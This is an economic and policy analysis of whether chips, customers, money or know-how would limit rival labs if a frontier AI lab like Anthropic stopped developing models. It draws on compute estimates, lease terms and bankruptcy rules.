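# Compute or ideas: what would limit rivals in replacing an AI lab that withdrew

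## What a withdrawal is and what it means for an input to be the limit

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training such a model takes many specialised chips, a lot of data and money, and staff who know how to put them together. Some of the people who do this work think it is dangerous, so people continue to argue about what would happen if one lab stopped. A common answer is that very little would change, because the other labs would carry on and one of them would take first place. Whether that is right depends on how fast the others could make up for the missing lab, and on whether computing power or knowledge would hold them back.

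Marina Favaro and Jack Clark gave a version of this answer in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). They argued that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and that the world would benefit from having the option to slow down. They wanted several labs in several countries to stop together, each able to check on the others. A single lab could stop immediately, they wrote, but that "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they thought was missing.

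Read literally, this is a modest claim. If the leading lab drops out, another lab leads by definition, whether it was a week behind or a year. The claim becomes a strong argument against stopping alone only if almost nothing changes except who leads. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made that further claim in January, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". His reason was that the formula is so simple that such systems almost emerge by themselves from the right data and enough raw computation.

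Similar reasoning has shaped company policy. Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model for safety when it is clearly ahead, but only while it believes it has a significant lead, so the promise depends heavily on how long that lead is.

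Many people repeat the claim, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, writes that one lab's pause would accomplish little, and cites Anthropic for it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for a way to slow the whole field. But the petition's text, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, refers to "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. That concerns what the lab would lose by slowing, and the loss could be ruinous even if the lab's absence set the frontier back by a year.

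"Nearly as fast" assumes that rivals quickly get the hardware and money behind the departed lab's work, and that they already have the lab's knowledge or can soon work it out. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. If rivals got the chips within weeks but the methods were lost, they would have more machines but get less out of each one than the departed lab did. Rivals would also be limited if every method were public but the chips stayed unavailable, because they would know what to build but have no more hardware than before to build it with.

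Amodei's recipe of data and computation does not include knowledge as a separate ingredient, which amounts to assuming that ideas are not scarce. Favaro and Clark come close to the same view. They argue that ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and that in between, large-scale research progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources". But as of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged, so some of those tools are the lab's own AI systems, including versions it has not released. A rival that rented Anthropic's old chips would not get those systems.

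### The inputs to a frontier model

Compute, the processing power of AI chips, is the easiest input to count, whether in chips, in the electrical power they draw, or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A lab splits its compute between research, which includes experiments and training new models, and inference, which means running finished models for customers or its own staff. A lab that stops developing models frees its research compute but still needs its inference compute if it wants to keep its customers.

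Data is the text, code, images and practice tasks that a model trains on. Much of it is public, but a lab's products also generate data that isn't. Amodei describes how companies learn from their customers where a model is weak, collect tasks that show the weakness, and train the next model on them. Whichever company serves the customers gets that information.

Some ideas are published, and any lab can use them. One example is the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models. Labs keep other ideas to themselves. Anthropic blacks out parts of its public risk reports, partly to protect details of its training methods, which suggests that it thinks those details have value to a competitor.

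Tacit knowledge is harder to pin down. It is the know-how that people and teams hold from practice and have never fully written out. Anthropic gives an incident that shows the kind of thing involved. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and the cause turned out to be a single obscure debugging flag. Nobody would publish a paper about that flag, yet a team that had never met the problem might lose days to it. (In this case Claude found the flag in about two hours, on what would normally have been two or three days' work, so AI may be making some of this know-how cheaper to replace.)

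Capital buys most of the other inputs, but a rival that has the money still has to wait for chips. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it raised about $81.3 billion, according to the analyst Nick Patience, against roughly $895 billion of commitments to buy compute. Some of those commitments are for capacity that has not been built yet, and one supplier still had to find its financing.

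### Four kinds of withdrawal

A withdrawal is a frontier lab's lasting halt in developing more capable models. The "pacing" that Amodei (2026) proposed in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* is not a withdrawal, because he says explicitly that it does not mean halting training. Nor is a temporary stop like the one Axios reports at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. How a withdrawal affects everyone else depends on where the lab's chips and knowledge go.

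| What the lab does | Its chips | Its knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Stops training but keeps selling its models | Stay with the lab, mostly serving customers | Stays with the staff; rivals can still study the products |
| Turns all its compute to safety research | Stay with the lab | Stays with the staff, apart from what they publish |
| Closes and releases its contracts | Go back to their owners, who can rent them to rivals | Scatters with the staff; unpublished records may go nowhere |
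| Sells itself or goes bankrupt | Pass to a buyer or to creditors | Passes to the buyer, as far as the staff stay on |

A lab that keeps selling its models gives its rivals hardly any hardware and, in the short run, few customers. Its research chips may move to serving users. A lab that turns everything to safety research also gives up its customers, so rivals gain revenue but no chips, and the field loses all the research compute the lab contributed. Michael Dickens (2026), in *A frontier AI company should shut down*, suggests something like this as an alternative to closing, with the whole budget going to safety research and global coordination until the money runs out. Without sales, though, a lab cannot pay for its data centres for very long, and its chips then go back on the market.

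Closing a lab frees more hardware than other kinds of withdrawal, but contracts determine when it becomes available. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investors' reading of Anthropic's share-sale filing, describes capacity rented from SpaceX that either side can give up on 90 days' notice, along with longer commitments with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Knowledge is harder to transfer than chips. Engineers can take their skills to new jobs, but a team that worked well together may not re-form anywhere.

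A sale transfers a lab's chips and knowledge together, so it comes closest to a withdrawal that changes only the leader's name. A lab may not get to choose how it withdraws. One reader commenting on *A frontier AI company should shut down* asked what would stop other companies from taking over a lab that tried to close, or from hiring away its people and acquiring its intellectual property, and whether a government might nationalise it first.

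Real proposals mix these kinds. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a conditional version in which a lab stops its frontier training runs, moves staff to product work and to alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), and starts training again if nobody follows. The lab keeps its chips and teams in the meantime, so it could come back fairly quickly. Irving leaves open whether the lab would also stop its small-scale research on capabilities. If it did not, its researchers would keep producing ideas, some of which could reach rivals.

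The effect of a withdrawal also depends on which lab withdraws. Dickens says he does not care which one does, and that may be fine for his purposes, but if the third-placed lab stopped, the frontier would be unaffected at first. In the simplest case, a leader six months ahead of the next lab stops, and the runner-up neither gains nor loses anything and improves at the same pace as the leader would have. Each further level of capability then arrives six months late. Chips released by the departed lab would shorten this delay, and losing a leader to learn from would lengthen it.

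### Ovens and cooks

In economics, the input that limits output is called the binding constraint, and the question here is whether compute or knowledge is the binding constraint for the rivals. Suppose a kitchen needs one cook for each oven, and each pair makes ten meals an hour. With six ovens and four cooks, it makes 40 meals an hour. A fifth cook would add ten meals and a seventh oven would add none, so cooks are the binding constraint. Once the kitchen has hired two more cooks, every oven is in use and ovens become the limit.

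This kind of shift has happened at Anthropic, where human review became the new bottleneck once Claude was producing much more code. Favaro and Clark connect this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. A rival that suddenly received a great many chips might then be limited by its supply of good experiments to run on them.

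Now suppose extra ovens can partly make up for missing cooks, because a cook with two ovens can keep a second dish going, though less attentively. Suppose also that the number of meals an hour is ten times the square root of the product of ovens and cooks. Four ovens and four cooks still make 40 meals an hour, and six ovens and four cooks make about 49. Any combination with the same product makes the same number of meals, so if one cook quits, the kitchen can get back to 49 by adding two ovens. If a second quits, it needs four more ovens, and if a third quits, it needs another twelve, which leaves one cook with 24 ovens. In the fixed-proportions kitchen, no number of extra ovens could have replaced even the first cook who quit.

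This second kitchen has no single bottleneck. Starting from six ovens and four cooks, a seventh oven raises output to about 53 meals and a fifth cook raises it to about 55. It makes sense to compare the gains from a little more of each, but on a common scale, because one more cook is a 25% increase in cooks while one more oven is only a 17% increase in ovens. Ten per cent more of either would raise output by the same 5% or so. If a cook and an oven cost the same, the kitchen should hire the cook. If a cook costs twice as much as an oven, it should buy the oven. A change in prices alone can therefore change which input is the "limit".

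AI development looks more like the second kitchen, at least in part. A lab with an inferior training method can often reach the same capability by spending more compute, and a lab with more research compute can run more experiments, so it is more likely to find the method it lacks. When Anthropic defines a doubling of the rate of progress, it applies the same multiplying rule in a made-up example, where three times the compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup". Taken at face value, this means that a rival whose methods were three times less efficient could make up the difference with three times the compute.

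The rule may overstate how much compute can help, because extra machines could sit idle without certain know-how. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, and its value for AI research is disputed. For rivals replacing a lab, the limiting input is the one that would shorten the delay most if they had a little more of it, comparing additions of similar cost. That input can differ between the first month and the twelfth.

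### The political reply

Some people who want a lab to stop think that all this misses the point. Dickens, responding to the claim that someone else will just build it, doubts that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could announce that its product might end the human race, and then close, without anyone reacting. He thinks governments would start to take the risk seriously. Several other labs have said they might like to slow down if their competitors did, and they would see that one had stopped. Dickens doesn't expect this to produce good regulation by itself ("Probably not"), but he thinks it is a better bet than continuing to race while doing some safety research.

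Irving's conditional pause is meant to get much of the same effect while giving up less, since the lab can start again. Eli Lifland (2026) makes a related case about countries in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The proposal is to pause AI research and development to buy time and show China that the concern is serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly if the talks fail.

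The writer Scott Alexander disagrees in *Against SURA* (2026), where SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He argues that if no global pause comes, the best remaining plan is for safety-minded labs to be as far ahead as possible, then use that lead for alignment research just before the others catch up, but a lab that has already stopped has no lead to use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), grants that extreme versions of stopping could do this damage. He expects reasonable versions to help on balance even if the race goes on, though he admits it is unclear whether the net effect would be good or bad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build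 AI safely.

This dispute bears on whether a lab should withdraw. It is mostly about what governments and other labs would choose to do afterwards, and it leaves open how fast rivals could fill the gap if they tried. A withdrawal that succeeded as a signal would hide that speed, because rivals slowed by alarm or a new law would reach the next level of capability later than their chips and knowledge would have allowed.

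## Counting the chips, customers and money a departing lab would leave behind

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates how much compute each leading lab uses. Labs run several makes of chip, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could, on paper, do as many 8-bit operations per second as the lab's own chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

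The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and are for December 2025, with 90% ranges in brackets. The notes on ownership and on 2026 draw on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Lab | Compute in use (millions of H100-equivalents) | Who owns the chips | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Plans to spend $50 billion on compute, about triple its 2025 bill |
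| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google | Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google | Rents SpaceX's Colossus 1 site (about 0.28 million) and part of Colossus 2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mostly Meta | Large cloud contracts starting up |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly SpaceX | About 1.1 million by mid-year, after renting some out |

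The ranges are wide because labs seldom publish these numbers. OpenAI has disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. The Anthropic figure is based mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, and a competitor isn't a neutral source. Epoch had to guess how much of Google's computing fleet goes to DeepMind, and anything from a third to two-thirds seems possible.

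These fleets have grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At Anthropic's 2025 average of about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, each fleet would equal 4.3 to 5.2 million H100s, and newer chips would raise that number.

Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet than the forecast. It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. In mid-2025, long-term rental cost about $1.30 to $1.60 an hour per H100-equivalent. Rental prices then rose by about 30% in four months, according to Benjamin Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. That would put the rate at roughly $1.70 to $2.10, at which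 $9.9 billion pays for 2.1 to 2.6 million chips running all quarter. Part of the gap arises because the spending covers July to September and the forecast is for December. But Anthropic bought about half of that compute on short-term contracts that cost significantly more, so the true number could be even lower. A range of 2 to 5 million chips is about as precise as the public figures allow.

The labs' fleets are easiest to compare in December 2025, when all the estimates refer to the same date. Anthropic then had about 7% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide, and its fleet was about a quarter of the size of the other four labs' fleets combined. Even if those four labs had received every Anthropic chip, they would have gained only about two months' worth of growth at the rate of OpenAI, whose computing power was growing about fourfold a year.

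Rivals probably would not have got every chip, because released chips would have gone to whoever paid the most. The five labs together used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest probably went to uses such as recommending posts and adverts, and to running models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry as a whole, which suggests that a leading lab could have outbid most other users.

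### Owned, rented and on order

OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use, so if either closed, the chips would stay with the companies that rent them out. Two of Anthropic's suppliers, Google and SpaceX, also run rival labs. Epoch excludes the chips that Google rents to Anthropic from DeepMind's total because DeepMind can't use them. If Anthropic left, Google could in principle give those chips to DeepMind without buying anything, though the timing would depend on the contracts.

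If DeepMind withdrew, by contrast, Google would still own the chips and would have plenty of other uses for them, including its advertising systems and its cloud customers. Rivals would get only what Google chose to rent out. Two labs with similar numbers of chips can therefore leave very different amounts of hardware available to rivals.

Chips on order should be counted separately from installed ones. In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to fund a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, but deliveries don't start until 2027. Including these chips in Anthropic's current fleet would overstate how many installed chips rivals could take over if it withdrew.

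The orders are still worth counting because they are now large compared with the existing fleet. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations for the 12 months after September 2026 come to $70.7 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its third-quarter compute bill is about $40 billion at an annual rate. So if Anthropic withdrew at the end of 2026, its place in the queue for new capacity might matter as much to rivals as the chips it was already using.

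### Research compute and customers' compute

The inventory has to separate chips used for experiments from chips used to serve customers, because a rival would value them differently. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives some of the clearest definitions of these two uses. It proposes that labs publish how they use their compute, so that outsiders could check whether an agreed slowdown was real.

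They define "serving customers" as the compute used to answer requests through a lab's apps or developer interface. "Capabilities R&D" covers running experiments, preparing training data, training more capable models, and using models internally for any of those purposes. "Non-capabilities R&D" is research that does very little to make models more capable. They also count the classifiers used to detect misuse, and idle chips, which may be spare, out of service or too new to be in use yet.

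Some inference counts as research because it helps build the next model. This includes running a lab's own coding agents and generating a model's attempts during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Dean and Larsen illustrate their scheme with a hypothetical lab that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D and 21% for customers, including 2% for conversations the lab later trains on.

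Real disclosures are coarser, and most of them are in dollars. Epoch AI works out from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a 60–40 split. In the first half of 2026 its compute bill was $8.9 billion, of which less than a third went to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That fits the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers that Kahn (2026) gives in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, which is 27% of the bill. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure. That is more than the whole compute bill, so it probably includes other research costs.)

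Anthropic published a finer breakdown of its research compute in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One reason it gave was that compute is among the easiest inputs to verify (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven research about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). If research was about 70% of all its compute, safety work used roughly 4% of the total.

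OpenAI appears to have devoted a smaller share of its compute to research than Anthropic did. Epoch estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, after giving R&D a higher share in 2024. If chips divide in the same proportions as dollars, OpenAI was using about 0.87 million H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 0.72 million. That would give Anthropic more than four-fifths of OpenAI's research compute, although it had only about two-thirds of OpenAI's total compute. Comparing the labs by total chips would therefore understate what the field would lose if Anthropic stopped.

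### The customers need chips too

The easiest mistake is to count all of the departed lab's chips as an addition to its rivals' research compute. Suppose the lab uses 3 million chips, 2 million for research and 1 million for customers. Its rivals together use 9 million, 5 million for research and 4 million for customers. If the rivals take over all 3 million chips and use them for research, their research compute rises by 60%, from 5 million chips to 8 million.

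But the lab's customers still have work they want done. If they all switch to the rivals, and the rivals need as many chips to serve them as the departed lab did, then 1 million of the 3 million chips will keep serving those customers. The rivals' research compute rises to 7 million chips, a gain of 40%. The field as a whole gains nothing, because the departed lab and its rivals together were already using 7 million chips for research.

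More generally, let T be the number of chips that reach rivals and S the number the departed lab used to serve customers. Let f be the fraction of that demand that switches, and e the number of chips a rival needs to do what the departed lab did with one. The rivals' research compute then changes by T − f × e × S. With e equal to 1, the same example gives these results:

| Chips that reach rivals | Customers who switch | Rivals' research chips |
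|---|---|---|
| 3 million | All | Rise from 5 to 7 million |
| 3 million | Half | Rise from 5 to 7.5 million |
| 1 million | All | Stay at 5 million |
| None | All | Fall from 5 to 4 million |
| None | None | Stay at 5 million |

The last row describes a lab that stops training but keeps selling its models. In the row above it, the customers have left but the chips haven't moved, and the withdrawal hurts the rivals' research. A situation like the one in that earlier row could easily arise for a while, because customers can leave faster than chips can. Kahn writes that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments, and that its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, less than it took in during the following three months.

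Rivals could keep their researchers' chips by raising prices, limiting how much each customer used, or turning people away. They would lose some revenue, and a lab that expected more chips soon might prefer to keep the customers. Labs would have to choose between research and customers because spare capacity is hard to find. According to Todd, rental prices for compute used to fall by about 30% a year, and the jump in early 2026 was the first sharp rise. He also doubted that Anthropic could keep up its revenue growth, because there wasn't enough compute available.

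The value of e is hard to know from outside. If a rival's models needed twice as many chips for the same work, the first row's gain of 2 million would shrink to 1 million. In that case, a lack of knowledge would look like a shortage of compute. The rival would own the chips, but without the departed lab's methods for running models efficiently, it would have to use more of them to serve customers.

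Some of the lab's inference also runs on cloud platforms it doesn't control. Businesses can buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Anthropic may not be able to move the chips that serve them to research. Epoch estimates that this inference used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. After a withdrawal, the cloud companies would still have the chips and the customers and would need another model to sell, so research would gain very little from those chips.

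### Money already spent and money promised

Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In the first nine months of 2026, it spent about $18.8 billion. Because Anthropic rents its compute, this spending left it with models, data and experience but almost no hardware. A rival can't recover the money and can benefit only from what it paid for, such as data centres that Amazon built with Anthropic in mind.

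Commitments are larger, and easier to mistake for money the company has. Anthropic's November filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, slightly more than its previous filing did. It expects about half to fall due before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic has promised to pay this mostly out of revenue it hasn't earned yet, and it told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to do so.

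If Anthropic withdrew, its suppliers would lose up to $900 billion in orders and look for other tenants, but rivals would not inherit that sum. The cash that exists is much smaller. The $81 billion from Anthropic's share listing would cover about 14 months of obligations at the coming year's rate, if the company had no other costs and no sales. That cash would belong to Anthropic and its creditors, and would reach rivals only indirectly, as payments to cloud companies they also use.

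### How the customers' spending would move

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter. If three-quarters of that spending moved to other labs, they would receive about $51 billion a year, roughly what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in all of 2026. They wouldn't need most of that money to serve the new customers. In the first half of the year, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, about 15 cents of each dollar. Rivals might keep less of each dollar, particularly if their models cost more to run, but they would probably still have a lot left for research.

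Customers who use up a rival's chips in the first month could therefore pay for more chips later. The delay depends on what the rival buys. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a lab could rent small amounts of compute almost at once, that buying tens of thousands of chips took about half a year, and that a new data centre usually took one to two years. In the first months, extra revenue would mostly help rivals bid for existing chips, including those the departed lab had given up.

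OpenAI, the largest rival by compute, also has other uses for the money. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It plans to spend more on compute for the year than it would take in over twelve months at that rate. Some of what Anthropic's customers paid OpenAI would go toward its losses, though that would also make OpenAI less dependent on its investors. Google and Meta can draw on profits from their other businesses, so new AI customers would make less difference to what they can afford.

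Demand for these products is growing so fast that customers would have good reason to look for a replacement. Epoch AI put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion by August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

Customers might switch even if the lab kept selling its existing models. In a June 2026 passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, the policy writer Dean W. Ball says that a lab recovers a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release. Then competitors' models improve, the lab's model is no longer at the frontier, and margins shrink. A lab that stopped training would have no newer model to restore those margins. After a few months it might increasingly resemble a lab that had closed, as customers left and the chips that had served them fell idle.

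Ball's point also applies to the rivals. With the leader gone, the next-best model would stay at the frontier longer, so its developer could earn more from it before anyone undercut it. The developer would then have more money to train a successor but less reason to hurry.

### Whether investors would follow

Investors are harder to predict than customers. Epoch argues that they prefer to fund compute in steps, checking the returns on one round before paying for the next. If so, a withdrawal could benefit a rival's shareholders, because the same customers would be choosing among fewer sellers and the rival's next results would probably reflect that.

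Suppliers and lenders might make it harder for rivals to take over what a departing lab left behind. Broadcom, which is also working on a custom chip for OpenAI, has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults. Other companies have been building for Anthropic, relying on payments that run for years. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic plans for poor demand, near the 10th percentile of outcomes, so that it can still pay its suppliers. Deliberate closure is a different kind of risk. After one lab closed this way, lenders might charge the others more or ask for guarantees that only Google and Meta could easily give.

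Ball also points out that the data-centre boom is based on the assumption that American AI companies can sell to practically the whole world. If a lab quit because it thought its technology was too dangerous, and governments responded by restricting sales, that assumption would fail for every lab at once. It's uncertain how much of the rivals' spending is a reaction to the leader's, and so how much they would want to invest once the leader had gone.

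If investors lost confidence, however, research would not suffer immediately. Most of the chips that rivals could use in the first year after a withdrawal are already installed or on order. The shortage of chips would appear mainly in the second and third years, when planned data centres would not open for lack of funding.

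## Whether rivals could take over the chips and contracts within months

Anthropic rents nearly all of its chips, so after a withdrawal rivals would have to get them from its suppliers. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

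A rival could get the chips Anthropic leases in several ways. Anthropic could assign the contract to the rival, which would take its place for the remaining years. It could sublet the chips to the rival and stay responsible for the rent. Or it could return the capacity to the owner, who could find a new customer. Commercial contracts usually require the owner's consent to an assignment or a sublease, so the owner would have much influence over who got the chips.

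Owners with their own AI labs, such as Google and SpaceX, might not offer the chips to other labs at all. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini (2026) notes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. OpenAI's capacity would probably be more open to bidders. OpenAI used to rely mainly on Stargate, its data-centre venture with SoftBank and Oracle, but has shifted towards renting from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* (2026).

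A chip supplier's willingness to release a lab from its contract would depend on current rents. If the lab pays $2 an hour for a chip, the supplier gains by taking the chip back when new customers are paying $3, but will want to hold the lab to the contract when they are paying $1.50. Short-term compute was much more expensive than long-term capacity in late 2026, so many of Anthropic's suppliers could probably have found new customers at a profit. This is uncertain, because the closure of a frontier lab would put many chips on the market at once and push rents down.

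### Getting out of the contracts

The terms below with the three big cloud companies come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and those with SpaceX come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| Supplier | What Anthropic has promised | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | About $3.1 billion a month once all the chips arrive | 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side, from January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other |
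| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Must pay the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract; must pay the difference if it spends less |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract, or for blocks of capacity it has not delivered |

The cloud contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly over their terms, the three minimum payments total about $34 billion a year. A lab that closed would still owe that, but a dispute over the debt wouldn't have to keep the machines idle. Unless the contract reserved particular machines, a cloud company could rent the capacity to someone else while it pursued the lab for the shortfall. It would then collect twice for the same hardware, so the lab would have a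 strong incentive to negotiate an early release for a fee.

SpaceX's terms are much looser. If Anthropic gave notice on the earliest permitted dates, it would be out of one agreement by early April 2027 and out of the other by the end of May, about four and six months after the start of December 2026. The amount at stake is large. At full delivery the SpaceX agreements cost about $37 billion a year, more than the average for the three clouds together. (They cover a smaller share of Anthropic's chips than of its bill, if short-term capacity still costs more per chip.)

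SpaceX can also give notice, so even if Anthropic stopped training and tried to keep all of its chips, it could lose this capacity to a company with a competing lab. 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, reported in *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, was asked in November about Anthropic possibly leaving after mid-2027 and replied that SpaceX would happily take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite. 凤凰网 also noted that SpaceX could use the chips for its own Grok models or offer them to other customers.

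Contracts for capacity that nobody has built yet are easier to leave. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either allow termination or depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance or a site. For example, the $34.9 billion promised to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. But Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027, so leaving these contracts would free very little hardware in the first year and would mostly affect what gets built afterwards.

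### If the lab kept paying

Anthropic could afford to keep its other chips for a little over two years on projected obligations, assuming no sales and no other costs. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and its share listing brought the total to about $213 billion. EconoTimes reports a projection that its obligations will rise from $70.7 billion in the first 12 months to an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030.

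Staff costs would shorten that period, and any contracts Anthropic managed to cancel would lengthen it. Anthropic might also lose some of the money it was counting on. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. A lab that had stopped improving its models would probably miss them. The Broadcom notes help pay Anthropic's chip rent, but their 9% interest is added to the debt, so relying on them for long would be expensive.

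Once the lab ran out of money, US bankruptcy law would change who decides what happens to its contracts. When a company files for Chapter 11, the procedure for reorganising a business that can't pay its debts, its suppliers generally can't cancel contracts just because it has filed. With the court's approval, the company chooses which contracts to keep, drop or transfer to a buyer. If it drops a lease, the owner gets the machines back and can claim for its losses, but may recover only part of them. If it transfers a contract, the buyer has to cover any missed payments and show that it can meet future ones.

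The court can often approve such a transfer even if the contract forbids it. A rival could therefore buy a lab's right to cheap Amazon chips over Amazon's objection, which it could hardly do without the court's approval. Exceptions include some licences of intellectual property. A cloud company might argue that its service falls under an exception, and that dispute could take months.

A financially healthy lab might not be able to use this route. In 2023 a US appeals court threw out the bankruptcy of LTL Management, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, because it was not in financial distress. A lab with $213 billion in the bank could face the same objection, although its lawyers would point to the $900 billion it had promised to spend.

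A bankruptcy sale doesn't have to include chips. When Character.AI, which runs a service for chatting with AI characters, sold itself through bankruptcy in 2026, the buyer received a platform and user data. The buyer of a failed frontier lab might likewise want its product and customers, and leave most of the chip leases for others to bid on.

### The Colossus 1 lease

One large set of chips passed quickly between rival labs in 2026. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of power. The site belongs to SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI (now called SpaceXAI). Anthropic expected to have all the capacity within the month and planned to move some inference there within days, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Taps SpaceX's Colossus 1 to Ease Claude Capacity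 Crunch*.

Anthropic wanted the chips to serve its customers. It had been rationing access to Claude, and on the day of the announcement it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool for paying subscribers. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* also describes the capacity as mainly for inference. By June the agreements covered about 325,000 chips, including some at the newer Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity online.

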